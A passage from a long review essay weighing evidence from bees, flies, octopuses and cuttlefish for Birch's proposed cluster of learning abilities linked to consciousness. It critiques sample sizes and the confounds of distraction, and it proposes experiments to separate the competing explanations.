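| | Sugar against quinine | Sugar against water |
|---|---|---|
| Bees trained on scented crosses | 15 | 15 |
| Bees trained on scented circles | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-trained bees visited more visual crosses than untrained bees | yes (p = 0.001) | yes (p = 0.036) |
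| Circle-trained bees differed from untrained bees | no (p = 0.24) | no (p = 0.92) |

The transfer was therefore one-sided. If bees remember the shape of a scent pattern and look for the same shape, those trained on circles should have favoured the visual circles, but they chose much as untrained bees did. The circle-trained bees may have learned their scent pattern less well. Lawson and colleagues checked this in the second experiment and found that bees trained on crosses distinguished the two scent patterns more sharply than those trained on circles.

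Lawson and colleagues consider whether bees explore a scent pattern bit by bit and build up an idea of its shape, as a person does when feeling for a clothes peg in a bag. They think a simpler explanation is likely, because they did not see the bees trace the patterns in flight or on foot.

Harrap, Lawson and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees*, tried the same thing with warmth. They ran heating wire under the lids of artificial flowers to make either a bar across the middle or a ring around the edge about 8°C warmer than the rest. Bees can learn to tell these patterns apart. The researchers trained some bees on the warm patterns and tested them on unheated flowers with black marks in the same places, then did the reverse with other bees. Each group, including the untrained controls, had 12 bees. The bees showed no detectable transfer in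 either direction (p = 0.48 and p = 0.16).

The failure is informative even though groups of 12 could miss a small effect. Dark parts of flowers warm more in the sun, so patterns of colour and warmth often coincide, and bees would benefit from using one to predict the other. If bees stored a pattern's layout in a general form that any sense could use, they should have transferred it between colour and warmth at least as easily as they did from scent.

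Harrap and colleagues offer two explanations. The bees may have learned only a local cue, such as that a warm edge means sugar, and not the overall shape of the ring. Alternatively, the difference may come from how the brain is wired. Pathways for smell and sight meet in the input region of the mushroom bodies, so a scent pattern and a matching visual pattern might excite some of the same neurons there. A bee trained on the first would then be drawn to the second without having learned any connection between them.

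The second explanation fits the results better than a general spatial code does. It allows transfer between some senses and not others. It also explains how bees could transfer at all when their colonies had never visited real flowers and they had therefore had little chance to learn that scents and markings share a layout. But nobody has recorded from the relevant neurons to see whether the two kinds of cross excite the same ones, and nobody has tested whether bees can transfer from visual patterns to scent. If the link is inborn, Birch would not count it as cross-modal learning.

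### Rhythms and rules

As Lawson and colleagues note, Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported in 2001 that honeybees that learned a rule of "sameness" with odours could apply it to visual stimuli they had never seen. An overlap between two particular patterns in the mushroom bodies would not explain this, because the bees transferred an abstract relation between stimuli.

Zeng, Barron and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about rhythm in *Flexible, abstract rhythm perception in bumble bees*. Their bumblebees learned to tell apart two repeating sequences of flashes and still recognised them when the sequences ran faster or slower. Bees trained with vibrations could recognise the same rhythm in flashing lights.

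Ning, ten Cate and colleagues (2026) replied to Zeng and colleagues within weeks in *Rhythm abstraction in bumble bees remains inconclusive*. They question whether the bees learned the rhythm as a whole. A bee might instead pick out one distinctive part of the sequence, although Zeng and colleagues designed the sequences to prevent this. The evidence would be more convincing if bees recognised a rhythm after the experimenters had lengthened the flashes and the gaps between them by the same proportion.

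Even if the critics are right, a bee that learned some local cue from vibration and used it to choose between lights has transferred information between senses. The disagreement then resembles the one about cubes and spheres, where most people accept that bees transferred some information but disagree about how much of the object or pattern it covered.

### Learning that one thing goes with another

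Cross-modal learning, the ability Birch names, has had less publicity. In *Honeybees link sights to smells* (1998), Mandyam Srinivasan, Shaowu Zhang and Hong Zhu reported that honeybees can learn to choose one colour after smelling one scent and a different colour after smelling another. The pairing is arbitrary, so the bees could not have solved the task with an inborn link between similar patterns. This makes the result better evidence for Birch's purposes than the experiment with cubes and spheres.

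In *Crossmodal interactions between olfactory and visual learning in Drosophila* (2005), Jianzeng Guo and Aike Guo tested single fruit flies that were fixed in place but could steer by beating their wings. They first presented a visual pattern and an odour together, without punishment. When they then punished a fly in the presence of only one of the two, it afterwards avoided the other as well. The fly must have connected the two stimuli before either was paired with punishment. However, it might have treated them as one compound stimulus and later reacted to part of it, which is less demanding than learning that one stimulus predicts another.

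Guo and Guo also found that training flies with both cues together made each cue easier to remember separately, even when it was faint. This is the third ability in the table, and results from bees are mixed. According to *Temporal configuration and modality of components*, free-flying pollinators generally learn and remember better when signals reach them through two senses, but restrained bumblebees that received both signals at once did not consistently do so. Free flight may exaggerate the benefit, since a colour can help a bee find a flower from a distance without improving its memory of the scent.

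Adding a second cue does not always help either. In another experiment by Lawson and colleagues, 55 bees learned to choose between flowers with faint green markings, some of which also had a scent pattern. On average, the scent made no difference to how fast they learned. But bees learned faster when the scent came from the marked wells than when one pattern was a circle and the other a cross (p = 0.003 for the interaction). The researchers suggest that a bee moving over a flower with matching patterns gets both signals at the same time, so that each strengthens learning about the other in the mushroom bodies.

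Zeynep Okray and colleagues (2023), in *Multisensory learning binds neurons into a cross-modal memory engram*, worked out how training with two senses strengthens memory in flies. They trained flies to associate colours and odours with a reward or a punishment. Flies trained with both cues later remembered better, even when tested with only the colour or only the odour.

Before training, some of the fly's Kenyon cells respond to colours and others to odours. The dopamine that signals the reward or punishment lifts local inhibition on a serotonin-releasing neuron that runs alongside both groups. The neuron can then carry excitation from one group to the other, so after training, an odour alone activates cells that used to respond only to colour. The fly remembers better because more cells now take part in recalling the memory. When the researchers switched off the colour-responsive cells,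 the flies lost this improvement for odours as well as for colours.

The same bridging neuron might explain how a scent can call up a colour, so the first and third abilities may share a mechanism in flies. This creates a difficulty for Birch's idea of a cluster. If a fly's cross-modal learning depends on a particular connection between two groups of cells, damage to that connection might abolish this learning and leave trace conditioning and reversal learning intact. Experimenters could test this, because they can already switch off the bridging neuron in a living fly.

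## Learning in octopuses and cuttlefish

Researchers have tested octopuses less thoroughly than bees on the three abilities in Birch's cluster, even though octopuses are reputed to be the cleverest invertebrates. Some octopuses and cuttlefish can learn reversals. Researchers have a little evidence on whether octopuses recognise by sight what they have learned by touch, and apparently none on trace conditioning in either animal. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) recommended that British animal welfare law treat octopuses and cuttlefish as sentient, but learning was only one of its eight criteria.

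### The early reversal experiments

In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers trained common octopuses (*Octopus vulgaris*) to attack one plastic shape for food and ignore another, then reversed the rule. *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus* (Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues, 2017) reviews five of these studies, whose results conflict. In the most successful study (Mackintosh and Mackintosh, 1964), ten octopuses completed between 7 and 14 reversals each and made fewer errors as they went on. One eventually learned a reversal after a single error. J. Z. Young reversed the rule every day, whether or not his octopuses had mastered it. They got worse, most likely because they attacked less and less.

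Bublitz and colleagues identify three problems with this work. Many experimenters electrically shocked an octopus when it attacked the wrong shape. After the correct and incorrect shapes were swapped, an octopus that followed the old rule got a shock on its first trial, and many then stopped attacking. To keep them going, some experimenters first presented the newly correct shape alone, with food, but this taught the octopuses part of the new rule before the test began. The experimenters also probably lowered the shapes into the tank by hand, so the octopuses may have seen the experimenters and picked up unintended cues.

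The 1964 study avoided the first two problems, since it used neither shocks nor extra training. Cueing remains possible, although another researcher, Boal, found that octopuses did worse when a person moved the shapes, presumably because the movement distracted them. A bigger weakness is that a reversal counted as complete once an octopus got at least eight of ten trials right. An octopus choosing at random would do this in about one ten-trial block in eighteen (56/1,024), so over many blocks it could pass by luck.

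### Four octopuses and a screen

Bublitz and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid all three problems. They tested four female octopuses caught in the Mediterranean, each in her own tank with a monitor against one wall. A trial began when the octopus sat on a flower pot half a metre from the screen, which then displayed two black shapes, one on each side of a divider. If she touched the correct shape within ten seconds, an experimenter hidden by curtains moved a black-tipped rod up and down in a feeding tube and then delivered food through it. If she touched the wrong one, the shapes disappeared. To complete a phase, an octopus had to be at least 80% correct in two sessions of 16 to 20 trials, which is very unlikely by chance.

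Here is how many trials each octopus needed. Where one failed, the number in brackets is how many trials she had before the researchers gave up:

| Octopus | First rule | First reversal | Second reversal | Third reversal | Fourth reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 580 | 260 | 220 | 120 |
| 2 | 459 | 224 | failed (544) | – | – |
| 3 | 180 | failed (440) | – | – | – |
| 4 | 60 | failed (1,463) | – | – | – |

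Octopus 1 stopped cooperating during her fifth reversal, probably because of old age.

The researchers suggest that preferences for particular shapes may explain some of the failures. This fits octopus 2, who preferred the vertical rectangle. She learned slowly when the horizontal one brought food, learned faster when the rule was reversed to reward the vertical one, and failed when the rule changed back. It does not fit octopus 3, whose only reversal required her to choose the shape she already preferred. Octopus 4 learned to choose a house-like shape over a bird-like one in only 60 trials, so she may have liked the house from the start and never learned a rule.

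Octopus 1 improved steadily, and Bublitz and colleagues conclude that she learned more than how to respond to each shape. But she began her fourth reversal at chance, and they suggest that she may no longer have remembered which shape was correct. As with Strang's bumblebees, the improvement is therefore weak evidence that she understood the task.

Birch's argument also requires the reversal to be rapid. The two octopuses that completed a first reversal took 224 and 580 trials, far more than the bumblebees' 20 to 80 choices. The comparison is rough, because the researchers counted an octopus as finished only after she had kept performing well for two whole sessions, but the reversals were still slow.

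### Telling an octopus that it is wrong

The task may have been too hard to follow, since the only signs of a wrong choice were that the shapes disappeared and no food came. In *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, Bublitz, Dehnhardt and Hanke (2021) tested this with a simpler rule: touch the tube on the left, or the one on the right. Two octopuses trained only with food failed to learn even the first rule in 800 trials. The experimenters then put a black rod into the water after every wrong choice, and both octopuses learned the rule within seven sessions of 20 trials. Four others, trained with the rod from the start, needed 7 to 13 sessions.

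All six then completed at least two reversals, and one completed 13. Their first reversals took between 120 and 320 trials, but some octopuses later became much faster. One made 94 errors in its first reversal and only seven in its seventh, which it completed in 40 trials, the fewest the rules allowed. That was fast enough for Birch's purposes, but it took a good deal of practice. The researchers describe the rod as a neutral, harmless signal, but they also report that the octopuses sometimes turned mottled when it appeared, so it may have been slightly unpleasant.

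These results make the failures in front of the screen hard to interpret. An octopus that cannot reverse a rule about shapes may be inflexible, or it may need clearer feedback. Nobody has repeated the shape experiment with the black rod to find out which.

Cuttlefish have done better than octopuses on a similar left-right task. According to Bublitz and colleagues, Karson, Boal and Hanlon (2003) put cuttlefish in a chamber where they could not settle on the bottom, and let them escape by choosing the correct side. One cuttlefish completed eight reversals, and two met the standard after one or two errors. This looks like the rapid reversal Birch has in mind. However, the cuttlefish were escaping something unpleasant and the octopuses were working for food, so the results do not show that cuttlefish are more flexible.

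### Sight and touch

Octopuses would be good subjects for a test of cross-modal recognition because they have excellent eyes and handle much of what they see. Allen, Michels and Young (1986) and Kawashima and colleagues (2021) studied whether octopuses can recognise by sight what they have learned by touch, but both studies used very few animals. Small samples are a bigger problem with octopuses than with bees. Of Bublitz's four octopuses, one learned four reversals and two learned none, so a different choice of four animals could easily have produced the opposite conclusion.

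Larger experiments would need to control for taste. The review *Cephalopod Behavior* notes that an octopus's sense of touch may be linked to taste, and Boal warned that octopuses in earlier experiments could probably follow traces of food in the water. An octopus might seem to recognise an object by sight when it is following a chemical trail. Testing it with a picture on a screen would prevent this.

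Even a clear success would count for little in Birch's argument at present, for the same reason that the bumblebees' success with cubes and spheres does. A more relevant experiment would be to train an octopus to choose one shape on a screen after touching a rough ball and another after touching a smooth one.

### Waiting without a gap

No published experiment seems to have tried trace conditioning, in which a signal ends before the food or shock arrives, on an octopus or a cuttlefish. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues review the evidence up to 2024 and name trace conditioning as one of the kinds of learning that should count most as evidence of sentience. For learning in octopuses and cuttlefish, however, they cite several reversal experiments and no trace conditioning.

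The closest candidate for learning across a gap between stimulus and reward comes from the chambered nautilus, a more distant relative of octopuses and cuttlefish. Crook and Basil (2008) trained 12 nautiluses by pairing half-second flashes of blue light with food. The animals later extended their tentacles and breathed faster in response to the light, even 12 hours after training. Birch and colleagues call this classical conditioning and mention no gap between the light and the food. The 12-hour delay does not count as one because it came after the nautiluses had learned the association.

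A long wait before food does not show learning across a gap either. In *False memories in cuttlefish*, the experimenters placed a patterned tube in the tank and lowered a shrimp beside it 15 to 120 seconds later. The tube was still there when the shrimp arrived, so the cuttlefish did not have to remember the tube.

Cuttlefish can remember things that are no longer present. According to *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, they learned to approach one panel after seeing an item and another after smelling one. The researchers then presented a new item and made the cuttlefish wait three hours before choosing. All five chose the correct panel, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time (1/32). The experiment shows that cuttlefish remember how they perceived something, which some people may find more impressive than trace conditioning. But the cuttlefish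 were applying a rule they already knew to a remembered event, so they did not have to learn that a signal that has ended predicts something.

Other experiments test episodic-like memory, meaning memory for what happened, where and when. *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* compared six young and six old cuttlefish and found no detectable effect of age (p = 0.211) or of the length of the delay (p = 0.179) on the share of correct choices. Keeping track of time since a meal has something in common with full trace conditioning, but success at one kind of task doesn't show that an animal would succeed at the other. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* describes the usual trace experiment on fear, in which a sound ends and a shock follows 1 to 60 seconds later, and notes that animals generally don't need to consciously recollect any particular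 event to pass it.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to set up with Bublitz's screen. Researchers could show one group of octopuses a shape for one second, leave the screen blank for ten, and then deliver food through the tube. A second group would see the shape for the whole 11 seconds and while the food arrived. If the first group learned to approach the tube after the shape had gone, they would have learned to link the shape with food across a gap. The timing of their approach might indicate whether they had also learned how long the gap lasted.

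### Patience and learning in the same cuttlefish

To find out whether the abilities in Birch's cluster go together in individuals, researchers would have to give the same animals several tests, which they rarely do with invertebrates. Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) did so in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*. They let cuttlefish choose between food available at once and food they preferred but had to wait for. The longest waits the cuttlefish tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. The same cuttlefish also had to learn which of two stimuli brought a reward and then learn the reverse, and those that waited longer for food learned better.

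The study tested only six cuttlefish, all juveniles, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks* reports that two more refused to take part. With six animals, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test. Even an ordinary correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.99. The result is therefore some evidence that patience and learning are related in cuttlefish, but it gives little indication of how closely.

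The link between waiting for food and reversal learning in cuttlefish is weaker evidence for Birch's cluster, because only reversal learning belongs to it. Both tasks also require an animal to hold back, from food within reach or from a stimulus that used to bring a reward. A cuttlefish that is good at holding back should do well at both, whether or not it is conscious. The Marine Biological Laboratory's *Fast learning cuttlefish pass snacking test* reports the researchers' suggestion that waiting lets cuttlefish choose better food when they forage. A more direct test of the cluster would give several dozen cuttlefish trace conditioning, reversal and cross-modal tasks, along with a delay conditioning task of similar difficulty. If Birch is right, scores on the first three tasks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the fourth.

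### The case for octopus sentience

The 2021 review informed the British government's decision to extend its animal sentience bill to octopuses and their relatives. Its criteria ask whether an animal has:

1. receptors for harmful stimuli
2. brain regions that integrate information
3. connections between the two
4. responses to harm that painkillers or similar substances can change
5. an ability to weigh harm against reward
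6. flexible ways of protecting an injury
7. associative learning
8. a preference for pain relief when injured

The authors acknowledged that instrumental learning, reversal learning and trace conditioning have stronger links to sentience than basic conditioning. But they counted any associative learning as relevant, because researchers still disagree about which kinds matter. Cuttlefish, for example, learned to avoid their favourite prey after experimenters coated it with bitter quinine. In a later test, 26 of 32 trained cuttlefish avoided the prey, while 26 of 34 untrained ones attacked it. The experiment is sound, but even a rat's spinal cord can learn avoidance when disconnected from the brain.

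The learning criterion made little difference to the overall verdict. The review reported high or very high confidence that octopuses met seven criteria, all except the fifth, and graded this as "very strong" evidence. Without the learning criterion, octopuses would have met six, which counts as "strong" evidence. Cuttlefish met four, which counts as "substantial" evidence, and would have kept that grade with three.

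Schnell and colleagues have since tightened the learning criterion to exclude conditioning in which a single signal overlaps with the event it predicts. In the published version, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), octopuses and cuttlefish each meet six of the eight criteria, squid five and nautiluses one. The evidence for octopuses is now rated "strong" instead of "very strong". Under the 2021 scheme, it would still be strong if octopuses met only five criteria.

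The most persuasive evidence comes from an experiment on pain relief by Robyn Crook (2021). She let octopuses explore three connected chambers, then injected eight of them in one arm with dilute acetic acid and confined them in the chamber they had liked best. These octopuses later avoided that chamber. When injured octopuses received a local anaesthetic in a different chamber, they came to prefer that one. Seven octopuses injected with salt water did not change their preference, and the anaesthetic did not attract octopuses that had no injury. Crook also recorded prolonged activity in the nerves between the arms and the brain, which the anaesthetic stopped.

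This experiment also involves learning, because the octopuses had to learn which chamber went with relief. It is better evidence of feeling than a reversal task because it indicates what the octopus wants. An octopus might learn that a horizontal rectangle brings food without feeling anything about either, but it is harder to explain why an injured octopus would seek out an anaesthetic if the injury did not feel bad. Still, the acid might drive avoidance through signals that the octopus never feels.

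Octopuses also tend their wounds. Schnell and colleagues describe an experiment by Alupay and others in which octopuses with a crushed arm held the injury in their beaks for at least ten minutes, and three of the five later wrapped other arms around it. Crook's octopuses groomed the site of the acid injection and stripped off some of the skin.

These criteria overlap, however. In her foreword to the 2021 review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton asks whether some are likely to occur together, such as the two about pain relief. Birch and colleagues treat Crook's experiment as relevant to the fourth, fifth and eighth criteria, and her observations of grooming also bear on the sixth. An error in that one experiment could weaken the evidence for all four, so meeting seven criteria is weaker evidence than seven independent findings would be.

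## Do the abilities fail together when an insect is distracted?

For Birch, the most important test is whether disturbing an insect's perception makes trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning all fail while simpler learning still works. No published experiment seems to have tested all three this way. The closest results come from honeybees that learned about odours while a light flashed. The flashes impaired trace conditioning and reversal learning, as Birch would expect, but it is doubtful that this happened because the bees were unaware of the odours.

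Fruit flies would suit such a test too, because researchers can switch their neurons on and off. According to *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence* (2015), flies can associate a colour with an electric shock that comes after the colour has gone. Grover and colleagues (*Nature*, 2022) studied how a distractor affects visual delay and trace conditioning in flies, and what part dopamine plays. They tested only one of Birch's three abilities, so their experiment cannot show whether the three fail together. The work on bees goes further because it includes reversal learning.

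### Distracting bees before the sugar

Alamia, Macri and colleagues (2023), in *Miniature cognitive architectures*, trained harnessed honeybees to associate a single odour with sugar. Some bees also saw a visual distractor at a random moment in the interval before the sugar. In delay conditioning, both groups learned within a few trials (46 bees trained without the distractor and 46 with it). In trace conditioning, which leaves a gap of several seconds between the odour and the sugar, fewer bees learned to respond, and the distractor reduced the number further (56 bees trained without it and 61 with it).

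This is the pattern Birch predicts for trace and delay conditioning, but groups of this size can miss a moderate effect. If about 70% of bees respond to the odour, the difference between two groups of 46 has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a drop in delay learning from 70% to 60%. Birch's prediction also requires the distractor to harm trace conditioning more than delay conditioning. That comparison combines the errors of all four groups, so the two effects would have to differ by about 26 points on any one trial to be clearly detectable. Alamia and colleagues plot confidence intervals but report no test of this difference.

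In a popular article, Macri, Baciadonna and Giurfa describe similar experiments with a second distractor, the stroke of a feather. They write that delay learning remained intact but that distracted bees failed to learn the trace task, which is a stronger claim than the lower response rate reported in 2023. A flash might interfere with learning in some way specific to vision, but this would not explain why a feather had the same effect. Macri and colleagues conclude that bees use "a form of conscious attention", though the results are much better evidence that bees use attention than that this attention is conscious.

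### Reversal under a flickering light

*Attention, awareness and flexibility in honeybees* (Catherine Macri and others, *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, 2026) reports an experiment that combined distraction with reversal. A Russian news article, takoekino.pro's *Ученые заподозрили пчел в признаках осознанности*, describes the procedure. Bees first learned that one odour came with sugar and another with salt solution, and then the experimenters swapped the pairings. After the swap, some bees also saw flashes from a white LED. Each flash lasted a tenth of a second, flickered at 50 Hz and came at a random moment in the five seconds between the start of the odour and the start of the sugar or salt.

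Here is when bees first told the two odours apart to a statistically significant degree, and what happened when the light flashed:

| | Delay training | Trace training |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | trial 2 | trial 2, 3 or 4 in different series |
| Reversed rule, no light | trial 4 | trial 5 |
| Reversed rule, with light | bees responded to both odours | bees responded less, and not reliably to the newly rewarded odour |

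According to takoekino.pro, nobody had tested reversal under trace conditioning in any animal before. The undistracted bees learned the reversal, but more slowly and less strongly than with delay training.

Piacente reports in a Spanish newspaper article, *Las abejas podrían tener una forma rudimentaria de consciencia, según un estudio*, that the researchers believe the light interfered with the bees' attention and with their ability to hold on to the connection between odour and reward over time. They suggest that bees use "consciousness-like" processes to do the latter. Neither news article gives the number of bees or the size of the effects, so the trial numbers in the table are a rough guide, because a difference becomes significant sooner when there are more bees.

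### Does this match Birch's prediction?

The flashes also disrupted the delay-trained bees, although Birch predicts that masking will spare delay conditioning. This doesn't necessarily contradict him, because those bees were also doing a rapid reversal, which he expects masking to impair whatever the timing. In 2020 he wrote that it would be "striking evidence" if masking switched off rapid reversal learning in bees.

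Learning a first rule is delay training, so it should survive distraction. In the 2023 experiment, distraction impaired trace learning but not delay learning. In the 2026 experiment, it impaired reversal. Together, these results would match most of Birch's pattern, in one species and with similar distractors.

The results are hard to combine because the earlier experiment used one odour and the later one used two. When only one odour is tested, a bee that extends its proboscis to every odour looks as if it has learned perfectly. The distracted delay-trained bees of 2026 responded to both odours, so the apparently unaffected bees of 2023 may also have been responding to any odour. Human experiments suggest that the number of stimuli matters. In the one by Carrillo and others, a distracting task impaired delay conditioning with two tones but not detectably with one. To settle the question in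 bees, experimenters would have to flash the light while the bees learned their *first* rule about two odours.

The delay-trained bees' mistake gives Birch some further support. They responded to the newly rewarded odour, so they seem to have learned that it now brought sugar, but they kept responding to the old one too. The trace-trained bees did not reliably respond to the new odour. On this reading, the light prevented bees from forming a new association when a gap separated odour and sugar, but not when the two overlapped.

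However, a single general effect could produce the same divergence. Suppose that before the swap, delay-trained bees respond to the sugar odour on 90% of trials and to the salt odour on 10%, while trace-trained bees, which learn less well, respond on 50% and 10%. Without the light, each group's two rates are exchanged after the swap. If the light slows learning so that both groups get only halfway, the delay-trained bees will respond to each odour on 50% of trials and the trace-trained bees on 30%. The delay-trained bees will seem to respond indiscriminately and the trace-trained bees to have nearly stopped responding, although the light affected both groups in the same way.

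The response rates could distinguish between these explanations. If the light slows all learning, distracted delay-trained bees should respond to the new odour less often than undistracted ones (50% instead of 90% in this example). If the light doesn't impair the learning of new associations when odour and sugar overlap, both groups should respond equally often.

The comparison is further complicated by a dispute over whether people need awareness for delay conditioning, as Lovibond thinks they do. Someone could count spared delay learning as a sign of consciousness on Clark and Squire's account, and impaired delay learning as one on Lovibond's. If either result can support the same conclusion, the experiment doesn't test it, so researchers need to say in advance which human result they expect bees to match.

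### Did the light hide the odour?

Birch counts distraction as a kind of masking, but his hypothesis is about whether the animal consciously perceives the stimulus, and the flashes are unlikely to have prevented that. A delay-trained bee smelled the odour for five seconds before the sugar arrived, and the light flickered for only 2% of that time. A person smelling coffee does not stop smelling it when a camera flashes. Clark and Squire's distracted volunteers, by contrast, were occupied by a film or a second task throughout.

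In trace conditioning, many of the flashes would have come after the odour had gone. A backward mask has to follow the stimulus almost immediately, so a flash two seconds into the gap comes too late to mask the odour. If such a flash impairs learning, it probably does so by disturbing the bee's memory of the odour, and the bee may still have smelled the odour consciously.

Because the flashes came at random moments, the researchers could sort their trials by whether the light flashed during the odour or after it. If only the later flashes impaired learning, that would suggest the light disrupted the bee's memory of the odour. If flashes during the odour impaired learning as much or more, the light may have affected how the bee took in the odour. That would be closer to the evidence Birch needs, though it could still be an effect on attention.

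### Attention, memory and startle

An explanation based on attention may need only a simple neural circuit. Alamia and colleagues simulated part of a mushroom body in which 78 neurons carry odour signals to 560 Kenyon cells, and a single output neuron triggers extension of the proboscis. Each synapse has an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent activity that a later reward can turn into a lasting change. They added an attention mechanism modelled on the fruit fly's dorsal paired medial neurons, which release serotonin. This mechanism adjusts how fast the traces fade, so that only the record of the odour lasts when there is a distractor.

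The model reproduced the results from bees. It learned well in delay conditioning and less well in trace conditioning, where the distractor also impaired learning more. When the researchers removed the attention mechanism, the model learned to respond to the distractor as well as to the odour. The researchers built in the ability to tell a useful signal from a distracting one, so the model does not show how real bees do this, and the simulated gap lasted only a fifth of a second. But the model shows that distraction can impair trace learning more than delay learning in a system that few people would call conscious.

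The same neurons might link two of Birch's abilities. The bridging neuron that supports cross-modal memory in Okray's flies also releases serotonin and seems to be of this type. If bees have a similar neuron, a distractor that disturbed it could impair trace conditioning and cross-modal learning together. The two abilities would then fail together because they depend on the same neuron, and Birch would need a separate argument that the neuron is related to experience.

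The light might also startle the bee, causing it to keep its proboscis in even if it has learned what the odour means. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers measured learning by the bees' responses during training, so they could not tell a failure to learn from a failure to respond. Testing the bees later without the light would separate the two. Startled bees holding back their responses cannot explain why the delay-trained bees in the 2026 experiment responded to both odours, but a flash might also arouse a bee and make it respond more to everything. Experimenters could check this with a third odour that the bees had never smelled.

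Arousal can affect learning as well as responding. In *Potentiation rather than distraction in a trace fear conditioning procedure*, Pezze, Marshall and Cassaday (2016) found that a light they had expected to distract animals instead improved their learning about a signal for something unpleasant, whether or not there was a gap between the signal and the unpleasant event. The effect depended on how noticeable the light was relative to the other stimuli, and the animals did not seem to learn anything about the light itself. Pezze and colleagues think the light made the animals more alert.

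Something similar may have happened when Szyszka and colleagues gave honeybees a puff of a second odour during the gap and the bees learned better. That puff always came two seconds before the sugar, whereas the flashes came at random times. Researchers could compare random flashes with flashes at a fixed time before the sugar. If the fixed flashes improved learning and the random ones impaired it, it would be hard to argue that the light works by making the insect's perception of the odour unconscious.

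The light was also new to the bees when the rule changed, so the distracted bees had to cope with two changes at once and the undistracted bees with only one. Flashing the light between trials during the first phase would have let the bees get used to it.

### The missing evidence

Nobody seems to have masked cross-modal learning in an insect. Birch suggests trying it on bumblebees that transfer what they have learned about a scent pattern to a visual one. The link between those patterns may be inborn, so a better test would use the arbitrary pairs of scents and colours that Srinivasan and colleagues taught to honeybees.

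A flashing light would be a bad distractor for such a task, because it could make the coloured light harder to see. If the bees then failed, the experimenters would not know whether the bees had lost awareness of the colour, stopped attending to it or been dazzled. To try one mask on all three abilities in the same species, researchers therefore need one that does not directly interfere with smell or sight, and the feather is the obvious choice.

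There is also very little evidence about whether the abilities go together in individual animals. The closest is the finding that cuttlefish that waited longer for food also learned better, but waiting is not in Birch's cluster. An insect experiment could use the far larger number of animals needed. Suppose the true correlation between trace conditioning and reversal learning in bees is 0.6, but half of the variation in each test score is due to chance. The observed correlation will then be about 0.3, and researchers would need about 85 bees to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also have to give the same bees a task outside the cluster, because a hungry, healthy bee is likely to do well at everything.

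Comparing species could show whether the abilities evolve together, but this is harder still. If honeybees and bumblebees inherited the abilities from a common ancestor, they are not independent cases, so adding more kinds of bee would help less than adding distant relatives such as beetles or crabs. Birch accepts that the search may find no invertebrate with enough of the cluster to make a strong case for consciousness.

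### One distractor, every task

The experiment could use harnessed honeybees and four tasks. In the first, a hard delay task, sugar overlaps with one of two very similar odours. The second uses two odours and a gap before the sugar, and the experimenters would record when each bee responds to check whether it has learned the length of the gap. The third is a reversal task in which odour and sugar overlap. In the fourth, a blue or green light indicates which of two odours will bring sugar and stays on until the sugar arrives. The experimenters would adjust the odours and the number of trials until undistracted bees did equally well at all four tasks, with perhaps 70% responding correctly.

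Half of the bees in each task would feel repeated strokes of a feather for as long as the odour lasted. In the reversal task, the strokes would begin only after the swap, but all the bees would have felt the feather between earlier trials, so that it was no longer new. An hour after training, the experimenters would test every bee without the feather. The explanations then predict different results:

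| What the feather does | Hard delay task | Trace conditioning | Reversal | Cross-modal learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes the odour unconscious, and Birch is right | survives | fails | fails | fails |
| takes attention away from the odour | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| disrupts memory during the gap | survives | fails | survives | survives |
| startles the bee into not responding | survives | survives | survives | survives |

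Suppose that distraction lowers correct responses from 70% to 40% in one of the last three tasks and has no effect on the hard delay task. The experimenters would need about 76 bees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between the tasks. Four tasks with two groups each would require about 610 bees, roughly three times as many as in the 2023 experiment.

The first two rows differ only in the hard delay task, so its difficulty should match that of the other tasks. Repeating the experiment with a different mask, such as a second odour immediately after a very brief first one, would help check the result, since this mask should depend less on distracting the bee. If bees failed all four tasks under both masks, most people, though perhaps not Lovibond's supporters, would conclude that the masks had disrupted attention or smell.

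## Mushroom-body models as explanations without consciousness

Since the 1990s, researchers have built computer models of the insect mushroom body. Some use a few thousand simulated neurons, which hardly anyone would call conscious, to solve problems that psychologists used to regard as advanced. If the same circuit is enough for a bee to solve these problems, the bee's success is weaker evidence that it has experiences. So far, the models can handle complicated mixtures of odours and simple reversals, and a fading trace in the synapses is enough for learning across a gap between two stimuli. They explain much less about how an insect might time the gap or recognise by sight what it has only touched.

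### From odour to action

When a honeybee smells an odour, about half of the projection neurons that carry signals out of the antennal lobe respond. They pass the signal to a far larger number of Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell of the type that most models copy receives input from roughly ten projection neurons, and in flies these connections are random. Inhibitory feedback then silences all but the most strongly driven cells, so in flies only about 5% respond to any one odour.

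Because so few cells fire, memories of different odours stay largely separate. Suppose one odour activates 200 of 4,000 Kenyon cells and an unrelated odour activates a random 200. Only about ten cells should respond to both, so what the insect learns about one odour will hardly affect the other. Similar odours share more cells.

The Kenyon cells connect to a much smaller number of output neurons, about 400 in the bee. In flies, some of these promote approach and others avoidance, and the fly's behaviour depends on the balance between them. An electric shock makes certain neurons release dopamine onto the synapses between Kenyon cells and the output neurons for approach. The dopamine weakens the synapses that the odour has just activated, so the balance tips towards avoidance the next time the fly smells it. Sugar has the opposite effect, because it weakens the active synapses onto the output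 neurons for avoidance.

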